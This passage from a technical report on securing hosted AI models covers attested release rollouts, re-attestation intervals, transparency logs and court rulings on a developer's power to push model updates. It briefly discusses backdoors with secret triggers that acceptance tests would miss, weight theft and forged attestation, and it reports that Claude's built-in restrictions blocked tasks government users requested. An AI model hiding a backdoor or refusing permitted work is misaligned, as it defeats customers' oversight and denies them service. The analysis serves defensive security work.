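| 1 | 990 | 10 | Both | All ten pass attestation and the output tests |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | Both | No new fault at ten times the traffic |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | Both | Speed and error rates hold on every type of hardware |
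| 4 | 0 | 1,000 | Both | Every machine has reported the new digest |
| 7 | 0 | 1,000 | New | None |

The first ten machines should include each type of hardware in the fleet. They receive about 10,000 requests on day 1. If the old release fails on 0.5% of requests, the owner would expect 50 failures from an equally good new one. The usual random variation is

√(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 7.

The owner could decide beforehand to stop after more than 71 failures, which is about three times that variation above 50. A release that failed twice as often would produce around 100 failures and almost certainly trigger the stop.

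Rare faults are harder to catch. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first group on day 1, but would appear about ten times a day across the whole fleet. The old digest therefore stays approved until day 7, so that the engineers can go back to the previous version.

Customers need the new digest before day 1. A hospital that has not added it will first refuse the ten new machines, and may not notice. It will then refuse half the fleet on day 3 and all of it on day 4.

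While both digests are valid, a customer who cannot choose which machine handles its requests should give the service the lower of the two releases' classes. If the old release has a serious flaw, the class stays low until the old digest is no longer valid, even when 99% of the machines have the patch. A customer can raise the class sooner by removing the old digest from its own list of accepted digests, but fewer machines will then be available to it.

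A security patch justifies a faster schedule. If a restart takes six minutes and the owner updates 50 machines at a time, updating the whole fleet takes two hours, with 5% of its capacity offline during that time. The owner might test the first group for one hour instead of a day, and withdraw the old digest as soon as the last machine changes.

Suppose seven of the 1,000 machines were switched off for repair during the update. The owner should record 993 machines as updated and seven as unknown, because the lack of a report doesn't show that a machine was updated. When the seven return and request the key with the old image, the broker should refuse. A machine still running the old release can keep using its key until its key permission expires, so the owner has to count running machines as well as those that restart.

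### How often to attest again

Patidar and colleagues' system repeats attestation about every 72 minutes. One of several validators that check the machines sends a new nonce. The VM returns a TDX quote that includes its GPU report in the signed field, so one signature covers both. A machine that fails goes offline at once, and Kubernetes moves its work to other machines.

The network also calculates payments to its providers every 72 minutes, so that interval isn't necessarily right for another deployment. B's owner has to consider what could happen between two checks.

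Some changes leave a record. If B records each new adapter in RTMR3, a check an hour later will reveal an unapproved adapter even if the attacker has already removed it, because software can only extend the register. A restart would clear the register, but it would also destroy the temporary key that B generated at boot. The verifier should therefore treat a new public key as a sign of a restart and ask the operator to explain it.

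Repeated checks would still miss an attacker who exploited a bug in the running program, because the exploit doesn't change the boot measurements. They also don't protect against forged quotes. Patidar and colleagues assume that a provider with full physical control of the machine cannot forge attestation signatures, but TEE.fail showed that forgery is possible on some of the processors they recommend.

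A change may do damage before the next check detects it. Over a 10-gigabit connection, 140 GB of weights can leave in under two minutes. Repeated attestation is therefore a poor defence against the theft of weights. Preventing that theft depends much more on refusing to give a bad machine the key. Repeated attestation is more useful for protecting prompts. If the hospital sends 100 an hour, a 72-minute interval limits the exposure to about 120 prompts.

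The interval also determines how quickly a new policy takes effect. If the owner withdraws a digest at noon, a machine that passed at 11:59 can stay in service until 13:11. If customers then rely on a saved result for five minutes, some may still send prompts at 13:16. For a serious flaw, the owner should order an immediate check of every machine instead of waiting for the next scheduled check.

Shorter intervals increase the time spent on attestation. At about two seconds per check, 20 checks a day take 40 seconds per machine, while checking every five minutes takes nearly ten minutes a day. At that frequency, 1,000 machines would send 288,000 sets of evidence a day to the vendors' services. A short failure of one of those services could then take the whole fleet offline, leaving Kubernetes no attested machine to move the work to. The policy should allow a short grace period when a check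 gets no answer, but not when a check fails.

### Public logs of approved releases

Approved digests can also go into a public log. This makes it much harder for an owner to give one customer a special release without anyone else finding out.

The log is a hash tree whose leaves are the releases. To show that a release is in a log of 1,024 entries, the operator supplies ten hashes, or 320 bytes, which the customer can use to recalculate the root. Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. The operator could still show the hospital one log and everyone else another. To detect this, customers can compare the roots they received, or require signatures on each root from independent witnesses.

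Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known AI service that works this way. It handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the user's device. Apple puts the measurements of every production release in an append-only log, and the device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements appear there. To serve a malicious release, Apple would have to list it publicly or defeat the attestation. Requests also pass through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's network address from Apple and make it hard to direct one person's requests to a chosen server.

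A log entry does not show that a release is safe. When Apple announced the service in 2024, it promised to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant update became available first. A device may therefore use a release before outsiders have examined it, and only part of the source code is public. The log mainly helps by keeping permanent evidence of a bad release, which gives Apple a strong reason not to make one but does less for users whose prompts have already leaked.

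B's owner could improve on this by publishing the source code and image with each log entry and having customers wait 48 hours before accepting a routine release. The wait would give researchers a chance to object. Urgent patches would need an exception, and the owner should mark each exception in the log so that customers can see how often it skips the wait.

The log is only as reliable as the process that adds entries to it. Cohere treats its build pipeline, which produces the VM image and registers the measurements, as part of its trusted computing base.

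### The power to push updates

A developer that cannot read or change a running model may still be able to decide what runs next month. That power is an access right and belongs in the table of rights with the power to edit the key policy. In 2026, two US courts considered how much the power to choose future versions should count against a supplier.

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In March, the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

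The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, rejected one designation. It describes an arrangement that leaves little room for interference after deployment. Anthropic supplies the model but cannot access it, alter it or shut it down once it is on the department's systems. Each update replaces the whole model, and the cloud providers and the department test the new model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for use.

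The government's argument changed during the case. In a declaration on 17 March, an official warned that Anthropic might switch the model off or alter it during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in updates. The court said that many suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, and found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

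On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates, although the government no longer claimed that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The court's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), also relied on occasions when restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

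Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", which the appeals court held does not require a bad motive. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

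The supplier's motive affects which adversary to consider when assigning a trust class, but the supplier's power to update the model does not depend on motive. The appeals court was right to count that power, at least in this technical sense. But "could in theory push updates" covers very different arrangements. A developer who can replace a model overnight has much more power than one who must submit each new version to the customer's tests. The tests limit that power only partly, since they would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. They have this weakness for every supplier's models, so it does not by itself distinguish Anthropic from its competitors.

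The assessment should therefore record who can offer an update, who has to approve it and whether the relying party can refuse.

| Deployment | Who can change what runs | Can the hospital refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model owner | Only by leaving |
| B | The model owner, with two approvals | Yes, if its software accepts only listed digests |
| C | The model owner offers an update and the hospital installs it | Yes, while the old version's key permission lasts |
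| D | The hosting company | Only by leaving, and it may not notice the change |

In C, the owner can stop renewing permission for the old version, and the hospital must then install the new one or lose the service. Short key permissions protect the owner's weights, but they also give the owner more power to force an update. The hospital could ask for a contract that keeps each version available for, say, 90 days after its replacement is released, unless the old version has a serious security flaw.
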